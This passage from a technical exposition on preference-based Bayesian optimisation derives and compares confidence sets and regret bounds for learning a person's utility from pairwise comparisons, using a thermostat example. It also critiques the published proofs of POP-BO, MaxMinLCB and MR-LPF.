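Let $y_s=1$ if the agent preferred $x_s$ to $x'_s$ in round $s$, and $y_s=0$ otherwise. For a candidate function $f$, write $d_s(f)=f(x_s)-f(x'_s)$. The log-likelihood of $f$ after $t$ answers is

$$\ell_t(f)=\sum_{s=1}^t \Big[y_s\ln\sigma\big(d_s(f)\big)+(1-y_s)\ln\big(1-\sigma(d_s(f))\big)\Big].$$

Xu and colleagues keep every function in the norm ball whose log-likelihood is within $\beta_t$ of the best:

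$$C_t=\Big\{f:\ \|f\|\le B,\ \ \ell_t(f)\ge \max_{\|g\|\le B}\ell_t(g)-\beta_t\Big\}.$$

Suppose Ana compares 20 °C with 22 °C thirty times and picks 20 °C in 21 of the comparisons. The best-fitting utility difference is $\ln(21/9)=0.85$, with a log-likelihood of $-18.3$. A function that gives both temperatures the same utility has a log-likelihood of $-20.8$, so it stays in the confidence set if $\beta$ is at least 2.5. With a smaller $\beta$, the learner would conclude that Ana prefers 20 °C.

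### How Xu and colleagues choose the threshold

Their threshold is

$$\beta_t=\sqrt{32\,t\,B^2\ln\frac{\pi^2t^2N(\varepsilon)}{6\delta}}+C\varepsilon t,\qquad C=1+\frac{2}{1+e^{-2B}}.$$

The proof starts with one function $f$, fixed before any answers arrive, and asks how far its log-likelihood can exceed that of the truth. Let $p_s=\sigma(d_s(u))$ be the true probability that $y_s=1$. Then

$$\ell_t(f)-\ell_t(u)=\sum_{s=1}^t (y_s-p_s)\big(d_s(f)-d_s(u)\big)-\sum_{s=1}^t \mathrm{KL}_s .$$

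Each term of the first sum is noise, with mean zero given the past and absolute value at most $4B$. $\mathrm{KL}_s$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true answer probabilities and those under $f$, which measures how much worse $f$ predicts answer $s$ on average than the true probabilities do. It is never negative, so the proof drops the second sum. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality implies that the first sum exceeds $\xi$ with probability at most $\exp(-\xi^2/(32tB^2))$, and solving for $\xi$ gives the square root in the threshold.

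This covers one function in one round. To cover every round, the proof allows a failure probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2t^2)$ in round $t$, and these probabilities add up to $\delta$.

The best-fitting function depends on the answers, so the argument for a fixed function does not apply to it. The proof instead applies that argument to each of the $N(\varepsilon)$ functions in a finite cover that does not depend on the answers. It then uses a union bound, dividing $\delta$ by $N(\varepsilon)$ so that the bound holds for all of these functions at once.

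The last step extends the bound from the cover to the best-fitting function. Its nearest neighbour in the cover differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ at every option, which changes each answer's log-likelihood by at most $C\varepsilon$. The constant $C$ can be 2, because a utility difference changes by at most $2\varepsilon$ and the log-likelihood of one answer has slope below 1 in that difference. So the best-fitting function's log-likelihood exceeds the true function's by at most $\beta_t$, which means the true function is in the confidence set.

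### A threshold that excludes nothing

The theorem is correct, but its threshold is very large. For $B=1.5$, $\delta=0.05$ and $t=30$, $\beta_{30}\approx149$, even with $N=1$ and the discretisation error ignored, which both lower the threshold. Each answer contributes $\ln\sigma(d)$ or $\ln\sigma(-d)$ to the log-likelihood, with $d$ between $-2B$ and $2B$. Since $\ln\sigma(2B)-\ln\sigma(-2B)=2B$, the log-likelihoods of any two functions in the ball differ by at most $2Bt=90$ after 30 answers. This is below the threshold, so the confidence set is the whole ball, whatever the agent answered.

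The set can exclude a function only once $\beta_t<2Bt$. Squaring both sides gives $32tB^2\ln(\cdot)<4B^2t^2$, or

$$t>8\ln\frac{\pi^2t^2N}{6\delta}.$$

With $N=1$ this first happens at $t=102$. The norm bound $B$ cancels, so assuming a smaller $B$ doesn't make it happen sooner. The thermostat's kernel is never negative, so its utility differences stay within $\sqrt2B$, and the set cannot exclude anything before answer 230.

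A realistic $N$ delays the first possible exclusion further. With $B=1.5$, polynomials of degree 10 approximate every function in the thermostat's ball to within 0.009, and covering those polynomials gives $\ln N(1/30)\le 53$. With similar bounds for finer covers, exclusion first becomes possible at about 1,150 answers, even with the generous range of $2Bt$.

In applications, people therefore choose the threshold themselves. *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) extends the set to utilities that also depend on outside conditions, and treats $\beta$ as a hyperparameter. This may work well, but the theorem then no longer guarantees that the set contains the true utility function.

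### A constant threshold for a fixed function

Most of the loss comes from dropping the KL terms. Suppose $f$ reverses Ana's preference and gives 22 °C a utility 0.787 higher than 20 °C. Over 30 answers to this question, the noise sum has a standard deviation of 4.0, while the KL terms add up to 8.8. So $f$ can fit the answers better than the true utility function only if the noise sum is more than 2.2 standard deviations above its mean. The proof by Xu and colleagues drops the 8.8 and, with $B=2$, allows for a noise sum of up to 199.

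A different argument keeps both sums together. Consider the likelihood ratio

$$M_t=\exp\big(\ell_t(f)-\ell_t(u)\big).$$

Let $q_s=\sigma(d_s(f))$ be the probability that $f$ gives to $y_s=1$. Answer $s$ multiplies the ratio by $q_s/p_s$ with probability $p_s$, and by $(1-q_s)/(1-p_s)$ otherwise. The expected factor is

$$p_s\cdot\frac{q_s}{p_s}+(1-p_s)\cdot\frac{1-q_s}{1-p_s}=1.$$

So $M_t$ is a martingale with mean 1. This is true however the learner picks its questions, provided it uses only earlier answers to pick them. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has probability at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

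$$\ell_t(f)-\ell_t(u)<\ln(1/\delta)\quad\text{in every round } t.$$

For $\delta=0.05$ the right-hand side is 3.0, regardless of the number of answers. It also does not depend on $B$, and there is no need to divide $\delta$ among the rounds.

The best-fitting function still depends on the answers, so the cover has to come back. Applying Ville's inequality to each of its $N(\varepsilon)$ functions gives

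$$\beta_t=\ln\frac{N(\varepsilon)}{\delta}+2\varepsilon t.$$

For $B=1.5$ and $\varepsilon=1/30$, this is at most 58 after 30 answers. That is better than 149 but still of little use, because log-likelihoods in the thermostat example can differ by at most 64. The improvement is much clearer with more answers. For 1,000 answers and $\varepsilon=1/1000$, the same kind of polynomial cover gives a threshold of 127. The original formula gives about 3,170, which is more than the maximum possible difference of 3,000 between two functions' log-likelihoods.

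### Has anyone already done this?

The martingale argument is standard in statistics, and parts of it are already in this literature. Xu and colleagues credit the idea for their set to work on optimistic maximum likelihood by Qinghua Liu and colleagues and to *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making* by Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause (2023). The sets in the latter paper use a running estimate instead of the best-fitting function. The learner predicts each answer with a function fitted only to earlier answers, so the ratio of the likelihood under these predictions to the likelihood under the true function is again a martingale with mean 1, and the threshold $\ln(1/\delta)$ holds without a cover. Early estimates predict badly, however, and this bias makes the set larger. Emmenegger and colleagues reweight the terms to reduce the bias, and they warn that the weights matter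 even more in an RKHS, where the bias may never vanish.

When a utility function has only $d$ unknown coefficients, published thresholds do not contain $\sqrt t$ either. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) loosens a 2024 result by Lee and colleagues to get a squared radius of order $\ln(1/\delta)+d\ln t$, multiplied by a constant that depends on the shape of the logistic function.

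The $\sqrt t$ seems to remain in the conference version of Xu and colleagues' paper. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) cites that version for a regret bound of order $(\gamma_TT)^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is what a threshold of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ would give.

### A kernel for questions

The cover and the running estimate address the same difficulty. A third method gives a much smaller threshold here, but it requires a measure of how similar two questions are.

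Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024), in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, define the *dueling kernel* between the questions "$a$ or $b$?" and "$c$ or $d$?" as

$$k_D\big((a,b),(c,d)\big)=\big[k(a,c)-k(b,c)\big]-\big[k(a,d)-k(b,d)\big].$$

The dueling kernel is the inner product of $k(\cdot,a)-k(\cdot,b)$ and $k(\cdot,c)-k(\cdot,d)$, so it is a valid kernel on pairs of options. In the thermostat example, the question "20 or 22 °C?" has a dueling kernel of 0.79 with itself, 0.56 with "21 or 23 °C?" and $-0.35$ with "24 or 26 °C?". If Ana picks 20 over 22 °C, the learner raises its estimate of how much she prefers 21 to 23 °C. It also slightly raises its estimate of how much she prefers 26 to 24 °C, because her answer lowers the estimated utility of 24 °C, which is close to 22 °C, and leaves that of 26 °C almost unchanged. The dueling kernel between "20 or 22 °C?" and "22 or 20 °C?" is $-0.79$,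 as it should be, since both versions of the question carry the same information.

The function $h(x,x')=u(x)-u(x')$ belongs to the RKHS of the dueling kernel. Its norm is the smallest norm of any function with the same differences as $u$, so it never exceeds $\|u\|$. For the squared-exponential kernel the two norms are equal, because the space contains no nonzero constants that could be subtracted from $u$. Pásztor and colleagues prove that the norms are equal if the kernel's eigenfunctions average to zero, which they say holds automatically for common kernels on symmetric domains. The arguments above don't need this assumption, which fails for the thermostat because the kernel is positive everywhere, so its leading eigenfunction has the same sign at every temperature.

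### Averaging instead of covering

Ville's inequality also works for an average of functions. Let $g$ be a random draw from the Gaussian process with kernel $k$, independent of the answers. The average over $g$ of the ratios $\exp(\ell_t(g)-\ell_t(u))$ is again a martingale with mean 1, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, in every round,

$$\ell_t(u)\ge\ln \mathbb E_g\big[e^{\ell_t(g)}\big]-\ln(1/\delta).$$

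The Gaussian process serves only as a weighting here, and $u$ can be any fixed function in the ball.

It remains to compare the average with the maximum. Write $g=\hat f+w$, where $\hat f$ is the best-fitting function in the ball. Recentring the Gaussian process on $\hat f$ costs at most $B^2/2$ on the log scale. The terms linear in $w$ can only raise the average, because $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely and the mean of $e^a$ and $e^{-a}$ is at least 1. The remaining loss comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood, which is at most $1/4$ per answer, and a Gaussian integral gives its exact effect. The truth is therefore in $C_t$ for all $t$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

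$$\beta_t=\ln\frac1\delta+\frac{B^2}{2}+\frac12\ln\det\!\Big(I+\tfrac14K^D_t\Big),$$

where $K^D_t$ is the matrix of dueling-kernel values among the questions asked so far.

With $B=1.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the first two terms sum to 4.1. For any 30 questions about the thermostat, the third term is at most 6.1, so the threshold is at most 10.2, compared with 58 from the cover and 149 from the original formula.

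The third term is the information gain of the questions, with $\lambda=4$. Kayal and colleagues argue that the maximum information gain of the dueling kernel grows at the same rate as that of $k$. For Matérn kernels, this rate is slower than that of the threshold from the covering argument. With $\nu=5/2$ and one-dimensional options, the information gain grows like $T^{1/6}$, while $\ln N(1/T)$ grows like $T^{1/3}$, and a coarser cover that balances the two error terms only lowers the threshold to $T^{1/4}$. For Matérn kernels, the log covering number grows at the same rate as $\gamma_T$ only when the cover has radius $1/\sqrt T$, though Pásztor and colleagues treat $\ln N(1/T)$ and $\gamma_T$ as equal in order.

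### From the set to a new pair

We usually want to know how far the learner's estimate of $u(x)-u(x')$ may be from the truth, including for pairs it has never asked about. Xu and colleagues first bound the squared errors on the questions already asked. This takes a second application of Azuma–Hoeffding, which brings in another $\sqrt t$. Their theorem also seems to have an inverted term in its constant. It has a factor $m^2/H$, where $m$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function between $-2B$ and $2B$, and $H$ is a constant that equals 0.55 for $B=1.5$. The last lines of the proof lead to $1/(m^2H)$ instead. For $B=1.5$, the printed factor is about 240,000 times too small. The growth rates are unaffected, but an interval computed from the printed formula would be far too narrow.

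A shorter argument avoids both problems. Let $\kappa=1/m$, so that the log-likelihood of each answer has curvature at least $1/\kappa$ throughout the ball. No small move within the ball from the best-fitting function $\hat f$ can increase the log-likelihood. So if $u$ differs from $\hat f$ by $e_s$ on question $s$, its log-likelihood is lower by at least $\frac{1}{2\kappa}\sum_s e_s^2$. When $u$ is in the set, the drop is at most $\beta_t$, and therefore

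$$\sum_{s=1}^t e_s^2\le 2\kappa\beta_t .$$

The function $\hat f-u$ also has norm at most $2B$. Combining the two facts with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for every pair and any $\lambda>0$,

$$\Big|\big(\hat f(x)-\hat f(x')\big)-\big(u(x)-u(x')\big)\Big|\le s_t(x,x')\sqrt{4B^2+\frac{2\kappa\beta_t}{\lambda}} .$$

Here $s_t$ comes from the formula for the posterior standard deviation with numerical reports, with $k_D$ in place of $k$.

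Xu and colleagues use a different kernel here, $k(a,c)+k(b,d)$, which treats the two positions in a question as if they had separate utility functions. The resulting bound is valid but looser than necessary. No matter how many times Ana answers "20 or 22 °C?", the uncertainty about the reversed question, "22 or 20 °C?", starts at 1.41 and never falls below 1.12. With the dueling kernel, it falls to zero.

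Even the better formula can be too loose to be useful. Suppose $B=2$ and Ana has compared 20 with 22 °C so often that the learner's estimate of the utility difference is exact. For 21 against 23 °C, $s_t$ is still 0.63, so the formula allows an error of at least 2.5, although the norm bound alone limits the difference to between $-1.77$ and 1.77. Searching the confidence set directly gives a range from $-0.56$ to 1.68, which contains the true difference of 1.12.

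### Searching infinitely many functions

The *representer theorem* reduces the direct search to a problem with finitely many variables, even though the functions in the set have infinitely many degrees of freedom.

To find the largest value of $f(x)-f(x')$ over the set, the learner only needs to consider weighted sums of finitely many kernel bumps, centred at $x$, $x'$ and the options in earlier questions. The log-likelihood and the objective depend only on the values of $f$ at these options. Any $f$ in the set is a weighted sum of these bumps plus a remainder orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, the remainder is zero at each of these options, so removing it leaves the log-likelihood and the objective unchanged and cannot increase the norm.

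Let $\mathbf z$ list the values of $f$ at these options, and let $K$ be their kernel matrix. The smallest squared norm of a function with these values is $\mathbf z^\top K^{-1}\mathbf z$. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\mathbf z}\ z_x-z_{x'}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf z^\top K^{-1}\mathbf z\le B^2,\qquad \ell_t(\mathbf z)\ge \ell_t^{\max}-\beta_t .$$

The objective is linear, the first constraint defines an ellipsoid, and the second defines a convex set because $\ell_t$ is concave. Standard solvers can therefore find the global optimum. The learner computes $\ell_t^{\max}$ beforehand by maximising $\ell_t(\mathbf z)$ under the norm constraint alone.

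Xu and colleagues compare each new option with the previous one, so 30 answers involve at most 31 options. Finding the most favourable function for a new temperature then means solving for 32 unknowns. Choosing the best new temperature is a separate search, which may not be convex. For the thermostat, the learner could solve one problem for each of the 81 settings between 18 and 26 °C in steps of 0.1. In more dimensions, Xu and colleagues suggest gradient-based or derivative-free methods, or a solver run from several starting points. They also add a small multiple of the identity to $K$ before inverting it, because options close together make the matrix nearly singular.

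### Kernel logistic regression

Pásztor and colleagues get confidence intervals without searching a set. They estimate $h$ by minimising the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty,

$$h_t=\arg\min_h\ \Big[-\ell_t(h)+\frac\lambda2\|h\|^2\Big],$$

with the norm of the dueling kernel's RKHS. This is ordinary regularised logistic regression with questions as inputs. Some earlier methods fitted the answers by least squares, as if 0 and 1 were noisy numerical reports, which required the preference probability itself to lie in an RKHS.

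The representer theorem applies again and gives $h_t(z)=\sum_s\alpha_s k_D(z,z_s)$, where $z_s$ is the $s$-th question. In terms of the weights, the penalty should be $\frac\lambda2\alpha^\top K^D_t\alpha$. Pásztor and colleagues, Kayal and colleagues and *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) all print $\frac\lambda2\|\alpha\|^2$ instead, which gives a different estimator, although the proofs use the correct norm. If Ana answers "20 or 22 °C?" thirty times, the printed penalty on her estimated preference is 24 times weaker than the correct one, because spreading the same total weight over more copies of a question makes $\|\alpha\|^2$ smaller.

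The interval of Pásztor and colleagues is about the probability of an answer. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all pairs and all rounds,

$$\big|\sigma(h_t(z))-\sigma(h(z))\big|\le\beta^D_t\,s_t(z),\qquad \beta^D_t=4LB+2L\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{\lambda}\Big(\gamma_t+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)},$$

where $L$ is the largest slope of the logistic function, at most $1/4$, and $\lambda\kappa$ takes the place of $\lambda$ in $s_t$ and $\gamma_t$.

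The gradient of the penalised loss is zero at $h_t$. At the true $h$, it equals a sum of noise terms plus a term from the penalty. An inequality for martingales in a Hilbert space bounds the noise at all times, again without assuming that the questions are independent of earlier answers. This bound introduces $\gamma_t$. The proof then turns the bound on the difference between gradients into a bound on the difference between functions. The gradient changes slowly where the logistic function is nearly flat, so this step multiplies the error by up to $\kappa$. Cauchy–Schwarz gives the interval for a particular pair. If the estimate has norm above $B$, the proof first projects it back into the ball.

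The constant $\kappa$ needs correcting for comparisons. Pásztor and colleagues derive it for yes-or-no feedback on single options, where values lie between $-B$ and $B$, but also use it for comparisons, where differences can reach $2B$. For $B=2$ their definition gives $\kappa=9.5$, but differences on the thermostat can be as large as 2.83, which requires $\kappa=19$.

### What an adaptive choice of questions costs

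Kayal and colleagues use the same estimator but prove a narrower interval, in which

$$\beta=L\left(B+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{\lambda}\ln\frac2\delta}\right)$$

replaces $\beta^D_t$. The information gain has disappeared. In exchange, the learner must choose its questions without looking at the answers, and the guarantee is for one pair fixed in advance. Their algorithm meets the first condition by working in rounds. Within a round it always asks the question with the largest $s_t$, which depends only on the questions asked so far, and it looks at the answers when the round ends. Hu and Simchi-Levi describe the same contrast for numerical reports, where standard intervals for questions fixed in advance cost only logarithmic factors.

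A union bound extends the guarantee to many pairs. The 81 thermostat settings form 3,240 pairs, which raises the logarithm from 3.7 to 11.8 and increases the square root by a factor of 1.8.

The proof has a gap. It writes the error at a pair as a weighted sum of the noise in the answers, then applies a concentration inequality that requires fixed weights. But the weights contain the fitted function, which depends on those same answers. The proof also needs $\kappa$ to cover the fitted function as well as the true one, although the paper defines $\kappa$ from the true utilities alone. As the fitted function stabilizes, its effect on the weights should become small, so a similar result may well hold for large $t$, but the printed proof does not establish it.

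To compare the methods, suppose the learner asks Ana only "20 or 22 °C?", with $B=2$, $\delta=0.05$, $\kappa=19$ and $\lambda=0.25$. The table shows approximately how many answers each method needs to conclude that she prefers 20 °C, if the share of answers for 20 °C equals its true probability of 0.687. For the interval of Pásztor and colleagues, the calculation uses the information gain of the questions actually asked, which is smaller than $\gamma_t$.

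| Method | Valid for adaptive questions? | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard errors, checked once | No | 25 |
| Likelihood-ratio set, averaging | Yes | 90 |
| Logistic interval, Kayal and colleagues | No | 1,600 |
| Likelihood-ratio set, Ville and a cover | Yes | 2,100 |
| Logistic interval, Pásztor and colleagues | Yes | 48,000 |
| Likelihood-ratio set, Xu and colleagues, $N=1$ | Yes | 760,000 |

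Pásztor and colleagues point out that their intervals are narrower than the sets of Xu and colleagues, as the table also shows. But the difference comes from the threshold, not from the likelihood-ratio set itself. With the right threshold, that set needs far fewer answers than either logistic interval.

The two logistic intervals differ in width by a factor of about 5.5. Larger constants in the proof of Pásztor and colleagues account for a factor of 4, and the information gain accounts for only about 1.4. So in this example, adaptive questions widen the interval much less than it appears from the table. The information gain would matter more for rough kernels and many different questions.

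The logistic intervals are wide mainly because of $\kappa$, which accounts for the flattest part of the logistic function anywhere in the ball. Ana's answers to this question come from a steep part, where the corresponding value is 4.7. With $\kappa=9.5$, as printed, the interval of Pásztor and colleagues would need about 12,700 answers instead of 48,000. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) and *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) prove Bernstein-type inequalities for this setting, which use the actual variance of each answer instead of a worst-case bound. The second paper builds ellipsoidal sets around the logistic estimate, which have a simple shape but larger constants. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) applies a bound from this line of work to comparisons between whole sequences of actions.

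Logistic intervals are easier to compute. After fitting one function, the learner can compute the interval for any pair from a formula, whereas the likelihood-ratio set requires solving a new convex problem for each pair. The extra computation is no obstacle for a single thermostat, and the likelihood-ratio set with the averaged threshold looks like the better choice there. With thousands of options, the extra computation may be harder to justify.

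## Cumulative regret when one agent answers

Once the learner has a confidence set for Ana's utility function, it can choose what to ask her next. Ana has to experience the temperatures it tries, so a good question is informative without making her much less comfortable.

### Comparing each option with the last one

Xu and colleagues call their algorithm POP-BO, for "principled optimistic preferential Bayesian optimization". In round $t$ it compares a new option $x_t$ with the previous one, $x'_t=x_{t-1}$, and chooses the new option by

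$$x_t=\arg\max_{x\in X}\ \max_{f\in C_{t-1}}\big(f(x)-f(x'_t)\big).$$

For each candidate, the learner finds the function in the confidence set that gives the candidate the largest advantage over the previous option. It then picks the candidate whose advantage is largest, asks Ana to compare it with the previous option, and updates the set.

Before any answers arrive, the confidence set is the whole norm ball, and the largest possible advantage of $x$ over $x'$ is $B\sqrt{2-2k(x,x')}$. This advantage grows with the distance between $x$ and $x'$, so a learner that starts at 22 °C moves to 18 or 26 °C, where a function with $B=2$ could be 2.63 higher than at 22 °C. Later answers rule out the functions that are much higher at these extremes.

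Reusing the previous option also saves effort. If Ana still remembers yesterday's temperature, she needs to experience only one new temperature per query.

### From uncertainty to regret

Let $f_t$ be the function that attains the maximum in round $t$. Suppose that every confidence set contains the true $u$, which happens with probability at least $1-\delta$.

1. *Optimism.* Subtract the previous option's utility from both terms of the loss:
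$$u(x^*)-u(x_t)=\big[u(x^*)-u(x'_t)\big]-\big[u(x_t)-u(x'_t)\big].$$
Since $u$ is in the set, the first bracket is at most the maximum that the learner found, $f_t(x_t)-f_t(x'_t)$. The loss is therefore at most the difference between what $f_t$ and $u$ predict for the pair that Ana compares.

2. *Error for a pair.* Both $f_t$ and $u$ are in the set. By the error bound derived above, each differs from the best-fitting function on this pair by at most $w_{t-1}\,s_{t-1}(x_t,x'_t)$, where $w_t=\sqrt{4B^2+2\kappa\beta_t/\lambda}$. So the loss in round $t$ is at most $2w_{t-1}s_{t-1}(x_t,x'_t)$.

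3. *Cauchy–Schwarz.* The sum of the $T$ uncertainties is at most $\sqrt{T\sum_t s_{t-1}^2(x_t,x'_t)}$.

4. *Information gain.* As with numerical feedback, the squared uncertainties add up to at most $C\gamma_T$, where $\gamma_T$ is now the maximum information gain of the dueling kernel and $C=8/\ln(1+4/\lambda)$.

Since $w_t$ never decreases,

$$R_T\le 2w_T\sqrt{C\,T\gamma_T}=O\big(\sqrt{\kappa\,\beta_T\,\gamma_T\,T}\big).$$

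The learner does not need the previous option's utility, because it cancels in the first step. Xu and colleagues' proof has the same structure but uses their looser error bound in step 2.

### Where $T^{3/4}$ comes from

The published threshold $\beta_T$ grows like $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, where $N$ is the covering number at radius $1/T$. The regret bound contains $\sqrt{\beta_T}$, which contributes a factor of $T^{1/4}$, so the bound becomes $T^{3/4}(\ln N)^{1/4}\sqrt{\gamma_T}$. Cutting the average loss per round to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many queries when regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, compared with 100 times as many when it is of order $\sqrt T$.

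Xu and colleagues think that the extra $T^{1/4}$ is reasonable because a comparison contains less information than a number. But nothing in the query rule or the four steps produces it. The threshold obtained above by averaging over functions is at most a constant plus the information gain, and with it the same algorithm has

$$R_T=O\big(\gamma_T\sqrt{\kappa T}\big).$$

This is the rate of GP-UCB with numerical reports, apart from the factor $\sqrt\kappa$.

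The constants are still large. For the thermostat with $B=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, a rough calculation suggests that the bound falls below what Ana would lose if the temperature were left at 26 °C only after about 50,000 queries, or 137 years at one query a day. With the published threshold, it takes tens of billions of queries, even with $N=1$. The bounds are useful for comparing rates but not for predicting how long Ana will be uncomfortable.

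### Which options count towards the regret?

The proof above counts only the regret of the new option in each round. This makes little difference for POP-BO, because each new option becomes the reference in the next round, so the new options and the references have almost the same total regret. Algorithms that choose both options in every round need a regret measure that includes both.

*Average regret* is the gap between the highest utility and the mean utility of the two options compared, $u(x^*)-\frac12\big(u(x_t)+u(x'_t)\big)$. *Weak regret* counts only the better of the two, $u(x^*)-\max\{u(x_t),u(x'_t)\}$. If Ana compares 20 with 26 °C, the average regret is 0.99 and the weak regret is 0. Average regret makes sense if she has to spend a day at each temperature, and weak regret if she can look at both options and keep the one she prefers.

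A learner's average regret in a round is zero only if both options it offers are optimal. For Ana, that means comparing 20 °C with itself. She would be equally likely to give either answer, so the learner would learn nothing from a round with zero regret.

Pásztor and colleagues and Kayal and colleagues measure the average loss in probabilities instead of utilities:

$$r_t=\tfrac12\big[P(x^*\succ x_t)+P(x^*\succ x'_t)-1\big].$$

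For the comparison of 20 with 26 °C, this is 0.19. The two scales differ only by a bounded factor. Because the logistic function is concave above zero, a utility gap is always between 4 and $2B/(\sigma(2B)-\frac12)$ times the corresponding excess probability. The upper limit is 6.6 for $B=1.5$ and 20 for $B=5$.

### A leader and a challenger

Pásztor and colleagues choose both options together, in an algorithm called MaxMinLCB. Let $L_t(x,x')$ and $U_t(x,x')$ be the lower and upper confidence bounds on the probability that Ana prefers $x$ to $x'$, from the logistic intervals described above. An option is *plausible* if $U_t(x,x')\ge\frac12$ against every $x'$, so that it might still be the best. The algorithm picks

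$$x_t=\arg\max_{x}\ \min_{x'}\ L_t(x,x')$$

among the plausible options, and takes as $x'_t$ the option that attains the minimum for $x_t$. Pásztor and colleagues describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates the reply. The leader looks for an option that does well even against its most dangerous challenger.

Suppose only 20, 21 and 22 °C are still plausible, with these lower bounds on the probability that Ana prefers the row to the column:

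| | 20 °C | 21 °C | 22 °C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 21 °C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 22 °C | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The leader is 20 °C, which has the best worst case, and the challenger is 21 °C. With 81 thermostat settings, the learner can check all 6,561 pairs. In many dimensions, this two-level search becomes hard and only approximate methods are practical.

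To bound the regret, suppose all the intervals are correct. Then the best option $x^*$ is plausible, and the challenger was chosen to have the smallest lower bound, so $L_t(x_t,x'_t)\le L_t(x_t,x^*)\le P(x_t\succ x^*)$. The leader is plausible too, so $U_t(x_t,x'_t)\ge\frac12$. Together these give

$$P(x^*\succ x_t)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \tfrac12-L_t(x_t,x'_t)\ \le\ U_t(x_t,x'_t)-L_t(x_t,x'_t).$$

The leader's loss is at most the width of the interval for the question that Ana is about to answer.

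The published proof takes a different route and includes the false claim that the interval for $(x_t,x^*)$ is never wider than the interval for $(x_t,x'_t)$. One of the two cases in the argument for this claim reverses an inequality. The claim fails if, for example, the first interval runs from 0.41 to 0.95 and the second from 0.40 to 0.50. The theorem still holds because the shorter argument above gives the same bound on the leader's loss.

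The challenger's loss also has to be bounded. Pásztor and colleagues convert probabilities to utilities for this, at the cost of a factor $\kappa$, which they could have avoided. Since $\sigma(z)-\frac12$ is concave for $z\ge0$ and zero at $z=0$, a challenger worse than the leader satisfies

$$P(x^*\succ x'_t)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \big[P(x^*\succ x_t)-\tfrac12\big]+\big[P(x_t\succ x'_t)-\tfrac12\big].$$

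The leader was itself an allowed choice of challenger, so $L_t(x_t,x'_t)\le\frac12$. The last bracket is therefore also at most one interval width, and the average loss of the pair is at most one and a half widths.

Adding up the widths as in steps 3 and 4 gives regret of order $\gamma_T\sqrt T$, as for GP-UCB. The bound holds for all $T$ at once, so the learner doesn't need the number of questions in advance.

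Neither proof uses the rule for choosing the leader, so any plausible leader, even one picked at random, has the same guarantee as long as the challenger is the option with the smallest lower bound. The game may well help in practice, but the theorem doesn't show this.

### Asking in rounds

Kayal and colleagues remove one factor $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ by ignoring Ana's answers most of the time. Their algorithm, MR-LPF ("multi-round learning from preference-based feedback"), divides the $T$ queries into rounds of lengths

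$$N_1=\lceil\sqrt T\,\rceil,\qquad N_r=\big\lceil\sqrt{N_{r-1}T}\,\big\rceil,$$

with the last round cut short when the queries run out. For $T=10{,}000$ the rounds have 100, 1,000, 3,163, 5,625 and 112 queries. Within a round, the learner always asks about the pair of surviving options with the largest uncertainty $s$. At the end of the round, it fits a function to that round's answers and eliminates every option that is no longer plausible.

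The learner chooses the questions within a round without looking at the answers, so it can use Kayal and colleagues' narrower interval, whose width has no factor $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$.

Because each question is the most uncertain one available, no pair of surviving options can have an uncertainty above the round's average. After $N_{r-1}$ questions, every pair's uncertainty is at most of order $\sqrt{\gamma_T/N_{r-1}}$, and so is the loss of every survivor. The next round has about $\sqrt{N_{r-1}T}$ queries, so its total regret is of order

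$$\sqrt{N_{r-1}T}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_T}{N_{r-1}}}=\sqrt{\gamma_T T}.$$

The round lengths are chosen so that the length of the previous round cancels. The first round adds at most about $\frac12\sqrt T$ to the regret. There are at most $\lceil\log_2\log_2T\rceil+1$ rounds, so the total regret is of order $\sqrt{\gamma_TT}$ up to logarithmic factors.

One drawback is that the learner has to fix $T$ in advance. Another is that the interval contains $\ln|X|$, where $|X|$ is the number of options, and this is infinite for a continuous range. The usual remedy is a fine grid, which adds another logarithmic factor. More seriously, the proof of the interval has the gap described above, so the $\sqrt{\gamma_TT}$ bound is plausible but not yet fully proved.

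The table shows the rates for one-dimensional options. It omits logarithmic factors for the Matérn kernels and, for MR-LPF, also the logarithmic factors from the grid and the number of rounds.

| Kernel | POP-BO, as published | MaxMinLCB, or POP-BO with the averaged threshold | MR-LPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $(T\log T)^{3/4}$ | $\sqrt T\log T$ | $\sqrt{T\log T}$ |
| Squared-exponential | $T^{3/4}(\log T)^{3/2}$ | $\sqrt T(\log T)^2/\log\log T$ | $\sqrt T\log T/\sqrt{\log\log T}$ |
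| Matérn, $\nu=5/2$ | $T^{0.993}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{7/12}$ |
| Matérn, $\nu=3/2$ | No guarantee | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{5/8}$ |

For Matérn kernels in one dimension, the published POP-BO bound is sublinear only when $\nu$ is above about 2.41. At $\nu = 5/2$ it grows roughly as $T^{0.993}$, barely better than the trivial linear bound. Sharper estimates of the information gain and the covering number would improve this to $T^{11/12}$. Kayal and colleagues summarise the bound as $(\gamma_TT)^{3/4}$, which would be $T^{7/8}$, but they treat the log covering number and the information gain as equal.

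### Are comparisons as good as numbers?

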